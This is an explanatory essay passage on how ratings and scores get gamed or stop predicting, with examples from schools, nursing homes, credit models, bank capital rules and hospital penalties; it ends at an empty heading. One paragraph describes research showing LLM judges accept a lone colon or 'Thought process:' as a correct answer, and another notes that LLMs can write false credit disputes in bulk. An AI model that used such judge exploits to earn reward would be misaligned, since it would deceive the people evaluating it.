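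The inspection ratings are still useful. Chen and Dillender compared patients who happened to live closer to a highly rated home with patients who lived closer to a poorly rated one. Going to a highly rated home lowered the chance of dying within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points, or about 5%. If every home temporarily improves by a similar amount for the inspection, the inspectors overestimate all of them but can still rank them in roughly the right order. The ratings predicted survival better among homes that added fewer staff for the inspection. So an inspection may help a family choose between two homes but be a poor way to decide whether either meets a minimum standard.

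The switch to payroll records initially changed ratings less than the 12% drop suggests. CMS graded homes against each other, so many kept their stars because their competitors' figures had fallen too. But the records revealed a weekend gap that a two-week average had hidden. Williams and colleagues found that staffing was about 17% lower on weekends, and 38% lower for registered nurses, the most highly trained staff on the floor. KFF Health News' *1,400 Nursing Homes Get Lower Medicare Ratings Because Of Staffing Concerns* reported that CMS then lowered the staffing ratings of almost 1,400 homes, one in 11, because they had too few registered nurses or hadn't supplied the data to prove otherwise.

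### Learning the test instead of the subject

*Score inflation* occurs when a score rises more than what it is meant to measure. In schools, the usual cause is narrow training. The education researcher Daniel Koretz and his colleagues demonstrated it around 1990 in a large school district that had replaced one commercial test with another. Average third-grade mathematics scores dropped by about half a school year after the switch, then recovered within four years. Koretz's team then gave pupils the old test, and they did about as badly on it as earlier pupils had done on the new test in its first year. The pupils seemed to have replaced one set of test-specific skills with another.

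For whole states, researchers can use the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that samples pupils and carries no rewards or penalties for their schools. Each pupil answers only some of the questions, which makes the test hard to drill for. In Kentucky, fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state test between 1992 and 1994 but fell slightly on NAEP. Koretz told Education Week (2008) that the state's gains were "bogus".

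Texas became the best-known case because its scores had risen so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared gains on the state test with gains on NAEP, a national test, in standard deviations. For scale, small classes in Tennessee raised third-grade reading scores by about 0.25. Between 1994 and 1998, white fourth-graders in Texas gained 0.31 in reading on the state test but only 0.13 on NAEP. Black and Hispanic pupils gained up to 0.49 on the state test, compared with 0.15 on NAEP for pupils of color as a whole. If the NAEP gains accurately reflect how much pupils' reading improved, more than half of the improvement on the state test was inflation.

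The gap between Black and white pupils' scores also changed differently on the two tests. On the state test it shrank quickly, and by 1998 it was about half as large as on NAEP, where it had grown slightly. Part of the difference may be an artifact, because some pupils already had nearly perfect scores on the state test and couldn't go much higher. Klein and colleagues also suspect that schools with many poor and minority pupils spent more time on test preparation.

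Part of the Texas miracle was real. Fourth-grade mathematics scores on NAEP rose by 0.25 to 0.43, well ahead of the country as a whole, though gains on the state test were larger still. A few months earlier, another RAND team had praised Texas for its high NAEP scores after adjusting for pupils' backgrounds. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* examines the apparent conflict between the two papers, which appeared during George W. Bush's presidential campaign. The papers addressed different questions, and Texas could do better on NAEP than similar states even if its own test exaggerated its progress.

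Klein and colleagues also gave other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the state test. The correlations look ordinary for individual pupils and very strange for schools:

| Tests compared | Correlation between pupils' scores | Correlation between schools' averages |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford science and Stanford mathematics | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| State mathematics and state reading | 0.81 | 0.85 |
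| State mathematics and Stanford mathematics | 0.46 | 0.02 |

Averaging students' scores by school normally reduces noise and strengthens correlations. Yet across the 20 schools studied, a school's average on the state mathematics test did not predict its average on another mathematics test. One explanation is that the state averages partly reflected how hard each school had prepared for that test. But the sample was small and came from one part of the state, and Klein and colleagues warn against generalizing from it.

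More recent gaps between state tests and NAEP are smaller. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) used data from 2009 to 2024 and found that state tests overstate progress, relative to NAEP, by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. Two earlier comparisons had found 0.08. In Texas, the gap in white pupils' reading scores had grown by 0.18 in four years, or 0.09 every two. Some of the remaining gap may be legitimate, since states teach and test different things.

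### When a machine grades the essay

Whether an essay is harder to drill for than a multiple-choice question depends on who grades it. Traditional scoring programs graded essays on features such as length, vocabulary and grammatical errors, without judging the argument. Developers measured these features in essays that people had already graded, then fitted a formula that reproduced the human grades. Ellis Page, who built the first of these programs in the 1960s, called the features "proxes" because they stood in for the qualities he wanted to measure.

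A formula like that works as long as the people who write long essays with unusual words are good writers. In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, and a group of students built a program that turned a few keywords into grammatical nonsense full of rare words. A commercial scoring engine gave one of its essays, on privacy, 5.4 out of 6. Testing companies later wrote filters to catch such essays, but pupils can also learn to write long, ornate paragraphs that pass the filters.

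Texas began using a scoring engine widely on its state tests in the 2023–24 school year. The engine scores every written answer, and people check about a quarter of them, including those the engine scores with low confidence. The state education agency expected to save $15 million to $20 million a year. It said it had trained the engine on answers graded by people and that, unlike ChatGPT, the engine doesn't keep learning as it works. A surge of zeros on high-school essays alarmed school leaders, and the agency attributed it partly to pupils retaking the test. Dallas later had roughly 4,600 tests rescored, and around 2,000 received higher scores. The district picked tests it thought had been graded too harshly, so a random sample would have given a much better estimate of the engine's error rate.

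Large language models can respond to what an essay says, so they should be harder to fool with long words, but they can be fooled in other ways. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that models checking answers to reasoning problems often accepted a reply containing only a colon or an opening phrase such as "Thought process:". This finding concerns short answers with a known solution, so it doesn't show that pupils could pass an essay test that way. It is still a reason to test a new grader on nonsense before using it, as well as checking that it agrees with human graders on ordinary essays.

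### What a second measurement can and can't do

In each of these cases, the evidence came from an audit measure that the rated party hadn't prepared for: a drive on real roads, payroll records, or a test that no school had practiced. If the official score rises and the audit measure doesn't, the fault may lie in either one. Any car would do badly in a road test on a mountain in winter, and NAEP might leave out something that Texas schools had started to teach well.

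Audit measures can also be too noisy to show whether gains are real. NAEP typically tests about 1,750 pupils per state in each grade and subject. According to reardon and colleagues, its two-year trends have a reliability of 0.49, which means that about half of the variation between states' measured changes is error. State test trends are biased but less noisy, because nearly all pupils take the tests. In some cases, a corrected state trend predicts the true change on NAEP better than NAEP's own result does. Testing more pupils would reduce the noise but cost more. Research on the problem is also expensive. IES's *Developing More Effective Test-Based Accountability by Improving Validity Under High-Stakes Conditions* (2011) records a federal grant of nearly $1.6 million for a five-year project led by Koretz.

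Making inspections less predictable can improve care without adding more of them. Nursing-home inspections are unannounced, but 74% of them come between 40 and 60 weeks after the last one. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, found that homes make less effort after an inspection and more as the next one approaches, and that residents are more likely to die in the low-effort period. In their model, the threat of inspections saves 886 lives a year, and making the dates unpredictable would save 10% more with the same number of visits. However, some homes would go longer without a visit, so regulators would have about 2.7% less information in an average week.

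The hardest problem is deciding what to do with an audit's results. NAEP has stayed useful partly because it doesn't report scores for individual schools, so no principal gains much by preparing for it. But that also means it can't be used to identify which schools inflated their scores. An audit that could be used that way would soon have consequences for schools, and they would start to prepare for it too.

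Payroll records have already gone through this change. They exposed the old staffing figures as unreliable, and CMS then based the new staffing rating on them. Since October 2022, CMS has also given them to inspectors, according to HHS OIG's *Assessment of CMS's Early Use of Payroll-Based Journal Data*. A payroll is harder to inflate than a form, and a home that responds to the rating by hiring nurses for the whole year has improved its staffing. But homes still submit the data themselves, as HHS OIG points out, and their star ratings now depend on it, so CMS needs another source to check the payroll figures.

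## Credit scores and bank risk models that stop predicting

Payroll records gave a better picture of nursing-home staffing partly because, at first, no home's rating depended on them. Credit records can also become less informative when they are used to make decisions. A lender fits a model to past borrowers' records, finds which kinds of people usually repaid, and lends to new applicants who look similar. But once lending depends on the model, borrowers change their records and lenders change whom they accept, so the old pattern may not hold for the new loans.

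*Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) describes one way a score can stop predicting. A visible feature may predict an outcome only because it tends to accompany a hidden cause. For example, an old, well-kept credit card may be a sign of careful budgeting. If people acquire the feature without the hidden cause, the correlation breaks and the predictions get worse. The predictions can stay accurate if the feature itself affects the outcome, as when a driving course that earns a discount on car insurance also makes people safer drivers.

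### Predictions that affect the outcome

A model can also fail when nobody is trying to raise a score. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that considers an applicant risky and charges her a high interest rate. The higher payments then make her more likely to default. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict, and they measure a model's error on the data that result from using it:

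PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θ).

Here θ is the model, Z is a borrower's features and outcome, ℓ is the size of the error, and D(θ) is the population that results when the bank uses model θ. Changing θ therefore changes both the predictions and the outcomes. A model is *stable* if it has the lowest average error on the data it produces, so retraining it on those data changes nothing. It is *optimal* if it has the lowest PR when each model is judged on the data it would itself produce.

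The paper illustrates the difference with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic works for loans. Suppose half of a bank's applicants are risky. At a neutral interest rate, 70% of the risky applicants would default, and 30% of the others would. These rates are far too high for real loans, but they keep the numbers simple. The bank charges more interest when it predicts a higher chance of default. Each 10 points its prediction is above 50% adds 2 points to the actual default rate, and each 10 points below 50% subtracts 2.

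| Model | Predicted defaults, risky group | Actual defaults, risky group | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to loans at the neutral rate | 70.0% | 74.0% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

If the bank keeps retraining, its prediction goes from 70% to 74%, then 74.8%, and settles at 75%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a stable model when the data don't respond too sharply to changes in the model and the error measure is smooth and strongly convex. Without those conditions, retraining may never settle.

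The optimal model overstates the risk by almost seven points but still has the smallest error, because it pushes risky borrowers closer to certain default, and near-certain outcomes are easier to predict. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) warns that choosing a rule purely for accuracy ignores whether the outcomes it causes are good. A bank that wanted fewer defaults would choose a model that is not in the table.

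*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that stable models can be far from optimal. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains that the data a stable model produces can't show that the model is suboptimal. An auditor who saw that the model predicted a 75% default rate and that 75% of borrowers defaulted would find nothing wrong, even though the interest rate caused some of the defaults. To discover that, the bank would have to offer some similar borrowers a lower rate.

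### Mortgages that looked good on paper

The best-known failure of default models came from a change in lenders' behavior. The share of new American subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with weak credit histories, that ended up with investors rose from about 30% in 1997 to almost 85% by 2006. Lenders sold the loans through *securitization*, which bundles them into securities. Investors could see each borrower's credit score and the loan's size relative to the house's value, but not a loan officer's suspicion that the borrower was about to lose her job or that an appraiser had inflated the house's value. A lender that planned to sell the loan therefore had little reason to look into such things.

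Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) argue in *The failure of models that predict failure* that lenders increasingly made loans that rated well on the characteristics investors saw, even when other facts suggested a worse borrower. By the causal definition, this is gaming, although every reported number could be true. A 2009 version of the paper shows that lending came to depend much more on those numbers. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006.

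Rajan and colleagues then fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000, when securitization was less common, and used it to predict whether later loans would default within two years. For loans made in 2004, the model predicted a default rate of about 6%, but the actual rate was 13.9%. The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and small down payments. From 2003 on, they were also larger for people who hadn't fully documented their income and assets. A loan officer's own inquiries would have mattered most for these borrowers.

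Falling house prices also caused many defaults, so Rajan and colleagues tried giving the model more information. The table shows how far actual default rates exceeded its predictions, in percentage points:

| Default model | Loans made in 2005 | Loans made in 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to loans from 1997–2000 | 14.7 | 25.5 |
| Fitted to loans from all earlier years | 8.3 | 15.1 |
| The same, with the later change in house prices included | 4.9 | 6.1 |

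Even the last model, which used information that no lender could have had at the time, predicted too few defaults. House prices also can't explain the errors on loans from 2001 to 2004, because prices were still rising in the two years after those loans. As a further check, the researchers used earlier loans to predict defaults on low-documentation loans from 1999 and 2000, and the average error was close to zero.

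Default models can also fail without securitization. In *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, Kiefer and Mayock (2020) fitted models to mortgages made in each year from 2004 to 2016, including loans that lenders kept, and tested each model on the other years' loans. The models often failed badly, even for loans made after 2008, when private securitization had almost disappeared. A random forest, a machine-learning method that combines the votes of many decision trees, also became inaccurate quickly, even though the researchers had given it the later path of unemployment, interest rates and house prices.

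Kiefer and Mayock think the models stop predicting because the economy keeps changing how a borrower's characteristics relate to what happens to her later. For example, a high loan-to-value ratio is much less dangerous if the house gains value. Training on a mix of good and bad years made the traditional model more reliable, but barely helped the random forest.

Their results weaken the case that securitization was the main cause of the earlier failure. Yet a changing economy doesn't easily explain why the errors in the subprime data were concentrated among borrowers whose applications omitted the most information. Securitization and the changing economy probably both contributed. Neither depended on AI, since people decided which loans to make.

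### Why borrowers at 621 defaulted more than those at 619

A sharper test compares almost identical borrowers. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, had advised against lending to people with FICO scores below 620. *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2008) argues that private investors had adopted this number as a rule of thumb, which made a loan at 621 easier to sell than one at 619. If lenders screened less carefully when they expected to sell, loans just above the cutoff should have been worse than those just below it.

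One study examined more than a million securitized home loans from 2001 to 2006. Among low-documentation loans, more than twice as many had credit scores just above 620 as just below it. The loans just above 620 also defaulted more often, by about 0.5 to 1 percentage points against an average default rate of 5%, even though their scores were slightly better. For fully documented loans, the number of loans jumped at a score of 600, but default rates didn't differ significantly between the two sides. This supports the idea that lenders made less effort to find unreported information about low-documentation borrowers just above the cutoff.

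The design has a serious weakness because the main data contained only securitized loans, so they couldn't show whether a loan just above the cutoff was more likely to be sold. Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, used data that also included loans lenders had kept. They too found jumps in lending and defaults at 620, but no jump in the share of loans sold. In their account, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had told lenders in the 1990s to use the cutoff to decide how carefully to check an applicant, and underwriting software then spread the rule. Lenders still treated borrowers differently at the cutoff in 2008 and 2009, after the private securitization market had shut down.

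Keys and his co-authors replied that Bubb and Kaufman had mixed two separate markets, one for private investors and one for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Bubb and Kaufman answered that at least 18% of the loans in their main sample had at some point belonged to both kinds of buyer. In *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (2012), Keys, Seru and Vig later used data on both securitized and bank-held loans and again concluded that securitization had affected screening, but only for low-documentation subprime loans.

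The 620 cutoff is therefore weak evidence about securitization, but both sides accept that lenders checked applicants less carefully above it. That alone was enough to reverse the usual relationship between score and risk near the cutoff. A lender that approved applicants at 621 with few questions and investigated those at 619 ended up with safer borrowers at 619.

### What raises a consumer's score

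Borrowers can also raise their own scores, though this probably contributed little to the subprime failure. Rajan and colleagues reasoned that an artificially raised score should fall soon after the borrower gets the loan. Such falls were more common among people with high scores, but the model's errors were largest for people with low scores.

One quick way to raise a credit score is to become an *authorized user* of another person's credit card, which means being allowed to use the card without having to pay the bill. The card's history can then appear on the new user's file. If a parent with a 15-year-old card adds her son, his file looks better without any change in how he handles money. Some companies arrange this between strangers for a fee, which is clearly gaming. Between spouses, the shared record may be informative, because the same household income often pays both people's debts.

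With a *credit-builder loan*, the lender puts a few hundred dollars in a locked account and releases it to the borrower after she has made a series of monthly payments. The economist Jeremy Burke and four colleagues tested one by randomly encouraging members of a credit union to take it. On average, the loan didn't raise people's scores or make them more likely to have one. People with no other loans did better, while those who already had loans did worse, perhaps because one more bill was hard to pay. But scores predicted repayment as well as before, since the loan gave lenders real information about who pays on time and who doesn't.

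Consumers can also choose to add rent, phone or utility payments to their credit files. Experian Boost, a service from one of the three national credit bureaus, finds such payments in a customer's bank account. The customer has already paid these bills, so adding them changes only the file. It can still make the score more accurate for someone who has never borrowed but has paid rent reliably for ten years. However, Boost counts only on-time payments, so a tenant who paid 12 months out of 12 and one who paid 9 out of 12 may both have files that show no missed rent. The same bias arises when an insurer searches medical charts only for diagnoses that would raise its payment.

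Disputes can raise a credit score by removing information from the credit report. A consumer who finds an error generally has to contact both the credit bureau and the company that supplied the information, according to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *How do I dispute an error on my credit report?* Credit bureaus usually have 30 days to investigate and must delete anything they can't verify. Correcting a real mistake makes the score more accurate. But if a credit repair firm disputes every debt on a client's file, the bureau may delete true ones because a lender didn't answer in time, which raises the client's score without changing her ability to repay.

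A language model makes both kinds of dispute easier to write. It can help someone explain a genuine complaint clearly, and it can also write hundreds of false letters with different wording, which are harder to dismiss as copies of a template. Complaints to the CFPB rose from 3.2 million in 2024 to 6.6 million in 2025 (Berry, *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*, 2026). The agency blames credit repair firms and social media influencers. On June 24, 2026, it announced changes to its complaint process (PYMNTS, *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge*, 2026).

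Chen (2026), in *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold*, cites the AI governance researcher Chris Schmitz for a different explanation, that most of the increase comes from ordinary people who used to give up on the forms and can now complete them with AI. Chen reports a fivefold rise by September 2026 but gives no starting date, so the figure can't be compared directly with the CFPB's. The total number of complaints doesn't show which explanation is right either, because it includes both true and false ones. A better test would be to take a random sample of the debts that credit bureaus deleted after AI-written disputes and check how many were real.

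Removing true information from credit reports doesn't always make scores less accurate. In January 2025, the CFPB adopted a rule that would have taken medical debts off credit reports, arguing that they poorly predict whether someone will repay a loan. A federal court struck it down that July. If the agency was right about medical debt, the rule would have raised many scores and made them more accurate without any change in people's repayment habits.

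Lenders may soon be able to choose which credit score they use. In July 2025, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, announced that lenders could use VantageScore 4.0 instead of FICO for the mortgages they sell to the two companies. Competition could make scores cheaper and better. But if lenders could see both scores and submit the higher one, the average submitted score would rise without any change in borrowers. Suppose each score is right on average and has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 20 points. The higher of the two would be about 11 points too high on average. The real effect would be smaller, because both scores rely on much the same credit files and so share many errors. Requiring lenders to choose one score in advance for all their loans would remove the effect.

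### How a bank's estimate sets its capital

Banks that use their own default models can benefit more directly from a low estimate, because it reduces the capital they must hold. The Basel formula converts the bank's estimated default rate for an average year into a much higher rate for the kind of bad year expected once in a thousand years. Interest income and reserves should cover ordinary losses, and the bank must hold enough capital to cover the rest of the losses in that bad year.

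The table applies the formula to loans to large companies. It assumes that the bank loses 45% of each defaulted loan and that the loans last two and a half years on average:

| | Estimated default rate of 2% | Estimated default rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate in the very bad year | 19.0% | 14.0% |
| Loss in that year, as a share of all loans | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Loss beyond the ordinary yearly loss | 7.7% | 5.9% |
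| Capital required, after an adjustment for the length of the loans | 9.2% | 7.4% |

A bank that reports a 1% probability of default instead of 2% on €100 million of loans needs €1.8 million less capital, a cut of about a fifth. The borrowers are no safer, and the bank has less capital to absorb losses on the loans.

German banks could start using their own risk models in 2007, and they moved their loans to the new system in stages. Behn, Haselmann and Vig could therefore compare loans under the two sets of rules in *The limits of model-based regulation* (2022). They found that banks systematically underreported risk, and that those with the most to gain underreported it more. An earlier version of the paper reported that actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the banks' estimates.

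An estimate can be too low by accident. These models came into use just before the financial crisis, when defaults would have exceeded almost any forecast based on ordinary years. But a related German paper, *Risk weights, lending, and financial stability*, found no such error in the estimates for loans that remained under the traditional rules, where the estimates aren't used to set capital. An early version of *The limits of model-based regulation* also found that banks charged higher interest on loans made under the new system, although the official risk weights were lower, which suggests that the banks knew these loans were riskier than they reported. Like the mortgage research, these papers compare rules and incentives but don't test whether software made underreporting easier.

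The Basel rules require banks to compare their predictions with actual defaults, but this check can miss errors as large as those found in Germany. Suppose a bank has 1,000 loans and estimates that 1% will default each year, when the true rate is 1.5%. On average, 15 loans will default each year instead of 10. But even if the estimate were right, 15 or more would default by chance in about one year in 12. Defaults also tend to cluster, which makes it harder to tell a low estimate from a bad year. Regulators have since set a floor on modelled capital requirements, which limits how much low estimates can reduce them.

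Supervisors allow machine learning in these models. The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, added a section on it to its guide for internal models in July 2025. The section requires a bank to be able to explain how its model works and to show that better performance justifies the added complexity. These conditions make it harder to hide a bad model, but a bank could still build many versions that are about equally accurate and submit the one that requires the least capital. A supervisor who also saw the versions the bank rejected would be more likely to notice.

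## Whether outcomes improved when scores rose

Loan defaults can reveal that a bank gave its supervisor too low an estimate, because the bank can't keep its borrowers from defaulting. To test whether insurers, hospitals and schools improved when their scores rose, researchers need a similar outcome, one that is outside the formula and that the rated organization doesn't record itself. In health care, deaths work well because governments register them. For schools, researchers can use degrees and earnings, which colleges and employers report years later.

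To tell whether a rating or reward improved outcomes, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it. A highly rated hospital may have fewer deaths because its patients were healthier when they arrived, and deaths may fall everywhere because of a new drug. Most of the researchers' disagreements are about how to make this estimate.

### Star ratings and survival

People who expect to need a lot of care may choose different insurers from other people, so a plan's death rate depends on who joins it as well as on how good it is. Abaluck, Caceres Bravo and colleagues (2021), in *Mortality Effects and Choice Across Private Health Insurance Plans*, used plan closures to separate the effect of the plan from the effect of who joins. When a plan with a high death rate closes, its members usually move to a more typical plan, while members of a similar plan that stays open mostly remain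 in it. If the closed plan was causing deaths, its former members should then have a lower death rate than the people who stayed in the similar plan. If they were simply sicker, the closure should make no difference to their death rate.

The data cover 11.4 million person-years in Medicare Advantage from 2008 to 2011, when about 4.7% of members died each year. For every percentage point of extra mortality in a closed plan, its members moved to plans with death rates 0.72 points lower, and their own death rate fell by about 0.75 points, compared with members of similar plans that stayed open. On average, therefore, the plans themselves caused the differences in death rates. A plan one standard deviation better than average cut a member's yearly risk of death by 1.1 percentage points, or almost a quarter.

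Star ratings were little help in finding those better plans. Each additional star was associated with a reduction in yearly mortality of 0.11 percentage points (standard error 0.12), so the true figure could plausibly be anything from a reduction of about 0.35 points to a small increase. A reduction of 0.35 points would save 3,500 lives a year per million members, so the result doesn't show that the ratings were useless. Even then, they would explain only about 1% of the variation in plans' effects on mortality. Premiums were a better guide. Plans that charged $100 more a month had effects on yearly mortality about 0.58 points lower, although Abaluck and colleagues warn that raising its price wouldn't necessarily make a plan better.

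The method assumes that people in closing plans weren't already becoming healthier or sicker than people in similar plans. It also assumes that people who had to switch didn't pick replacements that were unusually good or bad in ways the death rates missed. The researchers found only tiny differences in age, sex, race and other recorded traits, but they couldn't check for differences in unrecorded ones.

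A bigger limitation is that these results predate 2012, when Medicare started paying the bonus, so they describe the stars before insurers had much money at stake. The link with survival could have become stronger since then if insurers earned their stars through better care, or weaker if they gamed the measures.

### The quality bonus

The best evidence for the years after the bonus began is about care rather than survival. *The Medicare Advantage Quality Bonus Program Has Not Improved Plan Quality* (Markovitz, Ayanian and colleagues, 2021) compared 3.8 million people in Medicare Advantage with 4.0 million people who had commercial insurance, which the bonus doesn't cover. The researchers calculated nine measures of care from insurance claims for 2009 to 2018 and looked for a change in the gap between the two groups after 2012, allowing for earlier trends. Healthcare Dive reports that four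 measures improved, four got worse, and overall quality didn't change significantly.

This comparison could understate the bonus's effect if commercial insurers improved for other reasons during those years. The nine measures also can't show whether anyone lived longer. Still, if the bonus had greatly improved care, most of the measures should have moved in the same direction.

In MedPAC's *Replacing the Medicare Advantage quality bonus program* (2020), the commissioners voted 17 to 0 to recommend that Congress replace the program. They wanted a small set of measures, scored separately for each local market, with plans compared on how they serve similar groups of members. Rewards would rise gradually instead of jumping at a cutoff, and the plans themselves would fund them. MedPAC's earlier outline (2019) called for measures of health outcomes and patient experience, with standards that insurers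 would know in advance.

In 2026, MedPAC still objected that the program cost too much, gave people too little information about quality and was a burden to administer. Members say they are satisfied, and scores on every measure in the national survey except flu vaccination stayed above 82% from 2018 to 2024. But when nearly every score is high, the survey does little to help people choose a plan. Markovitz and colleagues' findings add to MedPAC's case on cost, since $16 billion a year is a lot to pay when four measures improved and four got worse.

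### Penalties for patients who return to hospital

Medicare also penalizes hospitals when too many patients return within 30 days of leaving. Congress created the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program in March 2010, and the penalties began in October 2012, covering patients with heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. One extra readmission could cost a hospital five or six times what Medicare had paid for the original stay, according to Penn LDI's *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Increase or Decrease Mortality?* A return to hospital may mean that the first stay went badly, or that a very sick person got help in time.

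Readmission rates fell quickly after 2010, and the program became a well-known success for payment by results. But these rates include an adjustment for how sick the patients are. In simplified form,

adjusted rate = average rate × (actual readmissions ÷ readmissions predicted from patients' age, sex and diagnoses).

Suppose the average rate is 20%, and the predicted rate rises from 20% to 21% because patients' records list more diagnoses. The adjusted rate then drops to about 19%, even if just as many patients come back.

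*Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions* (Ody, Msall and colleagues, 2019) traced part of the decline in risk-adjusted readmission rates to a change in the format of hospital claims. Until the end of 2010, most claims had room for only nine or ten diagnoses, and 81% of admissions that November filled the available space. In January 2011, most hospitals switched to an electronic format with room for 25, and 70% of admissions then had 11 or more. When the researchers recalculated the rates for about 7 million admissions using only the first nine diagnoses on every claim, the extra decline that followed the 2010 law shrank by 48%, from 1.04 percentage points a year to 0.54.

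The timing of the new format was a coincidence, and Ody and colleagues don't regard the added diagnoses as gaming. The adjusted rate improved without better care or deliberate manipulation.

Another reason for doubt is that readmissions also fell among patients the penalty didn't cover, including those with other conditions and those at exempt small rural hospitals. Relative to each group's starting rate, the declines were about the same. Ody and colleagues conclude that the penalty either did nothing or led hospitals everywhere to change how they treated all their patients, with an effect about half as large as earlier research had suggested. They can't tell which from their data, because the exempt patients are a poor comparison group if the program changed their care too.

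A more serious claim is that the penalty caused deaths. Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, examined 8.3 million hospital stays from 2005 to 2015. After Congress announced the program, deaths within 30 days of discharge rose by 0.22 percentage points among patients with heart failure or pneumonia, according to NEJM Journal Watch. The researchers worried that the program had changed care in ways that harmed patients, according to The Hospitalist. Their method couldn't establish what caused the increase.

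The economist Atul Gupta explains in a note for Penn LDI that he reached a different conclusion because Wadhera's main figures leave out people who died in the hospital. Suppose 1,000 patients arrive, 50 die in the hospital, and 76 of the 950 who go home (8.0%) die within a month. Better care then saves 10 of the 50 who would have died in the hospital, but they are very ill, and 3 of them die at home within a month. Now 79 of the 960 discharged patients (8.2%) die. Deaths after discharge rise, although total deaths fall from 126 to 119. When Wadhera and colleagues counted deaths within 45 days of admission, including those in the hospital, they found no meaningful change for heart failure or pneumonia and a probable fall for heart attacks.

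They also compared all patients in one period with all patients in another, so a change in who was in traditional Medicare could have affected the result. For instance, if healthier people moved to private plans, the death rate among those who remained would rise even if hospital care stayed the same.

Gupta (2021), in *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*, compared hospitals that were more likely to be penalized with hospitals that were less likely. He predicted each hospital's chance of a penalty from its quality and its patients in 2006 and 2007, before the law existed, because regression to the mean would have distorted a comparison based on which hospitals actually paid. By his estimate, hospitals' responses to the penalty account for two-thirds of the fall in readmissions and also reduced deaths from heart attacks. An earlier version of the paper estimated that these responses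 lowered the death rate within a year of a heart attack by about 1.3 percentage points.

Gupta attributes only about half of the effect on readmissions to better care. Observers had feared that hospitals would hold returning patients in the emergency department or "under observation", where they don't count as readmissions. If that explains much of the other half, hospitals were gaming the measure, and some patients may have missed care they needed.

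Gupta's results are consistent with hospitals having changed how they treated all patients. If so, comparing penalized conditions with other conditions would show no effect, but comparing hospitals by how much they stood to lose still could. Gupta concedes that his method may not completely remove the effect of the new claims format, because hospitals with sicker patients had more diagnoses to add. The penalty probably reduced readmissions, but by much less than the official rates implied, and the evidence that it caused extra deaths is weak.

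### England's four-hour target

A cruder target seems to have saved many more lives. From 2004, the British government required hospitals in England to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours, a requirement it lowered to 95% in 2010. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid a fine of about $300 for each late patient, while the average payment for treating a patient was $140. Managers could also lose their jobs. One medical student complained that the department's computer screen lit up a patient's name after three hours.

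The four-hour emergency department target began everywhere at once, and there were no consistent national records of waiting times from before it. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, therefore looked at the large number of patients who left just before four hours. They used the rest of the distribution of waiting times to estimate how many patients would have left at each point without a target, and so how many the hospitals had hurried through. They then compared actual death rates with those expected if the target had changed when patients left but not their chances of survival.

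The NHS's four-hour waiting time target reduced the time affected patients spent in the emergency department by 21 minutes on average. For those who would otherwise have stayed more than four hours and now left sooner, the average reduction was 59 minutes. Deaths within 30 days fell by 0.4 percentage points, or 14%. Deaths within a year fell by about 3%, and IFS's *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* estimates that this meant around 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13 alone. The data on deaths come from official statistics, so hospitals couldn't adjust them as they might adjust recorded waiting times.

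Hospitals also gamed the target. They admitted about 12% more of the affected patients to a ward, which ended the time counted toward the target, but on average patients received no significant extra treatment there. These admissions helped raise the government's hospital payments by about 5%.

Gruber and colleagues compared different kinds of patients to find out whether the shorter waits or the extra admissions had saved lives. The target shortened waits most for patients with the most dangerous conditions, and their death rates fell the most, even though the target didn't raise their admissions any more than other patients'. When wards were crowded, hospitals made fewer of the extra admissions, but the target saved just as many lives. Both results suggest that the shorter waits saved the lives. The largest reductions in deaths were also for conditions such as sepsis and stroke, where doctors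 already knew that even short delays matter.

The estimate would be too favorable if hospitals had hurried the patients who were already likely to survive. The researchers found that the hurried patients were about the same age as the others and slightly sicker, which would make the true benefit larger than estimated. Hospitals might also have neglected people with quick, simple problems to rush those nearing four hours. But when many patients were close to the limit, new arrivals who could expect a short visit didn't wait unusually long. Still, 14% is a surprisingly large effect for 21 minutes, and it depends on a modeled comparison because every English hospital was subject to the target.

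### Two kinds of pressure on Texas schools

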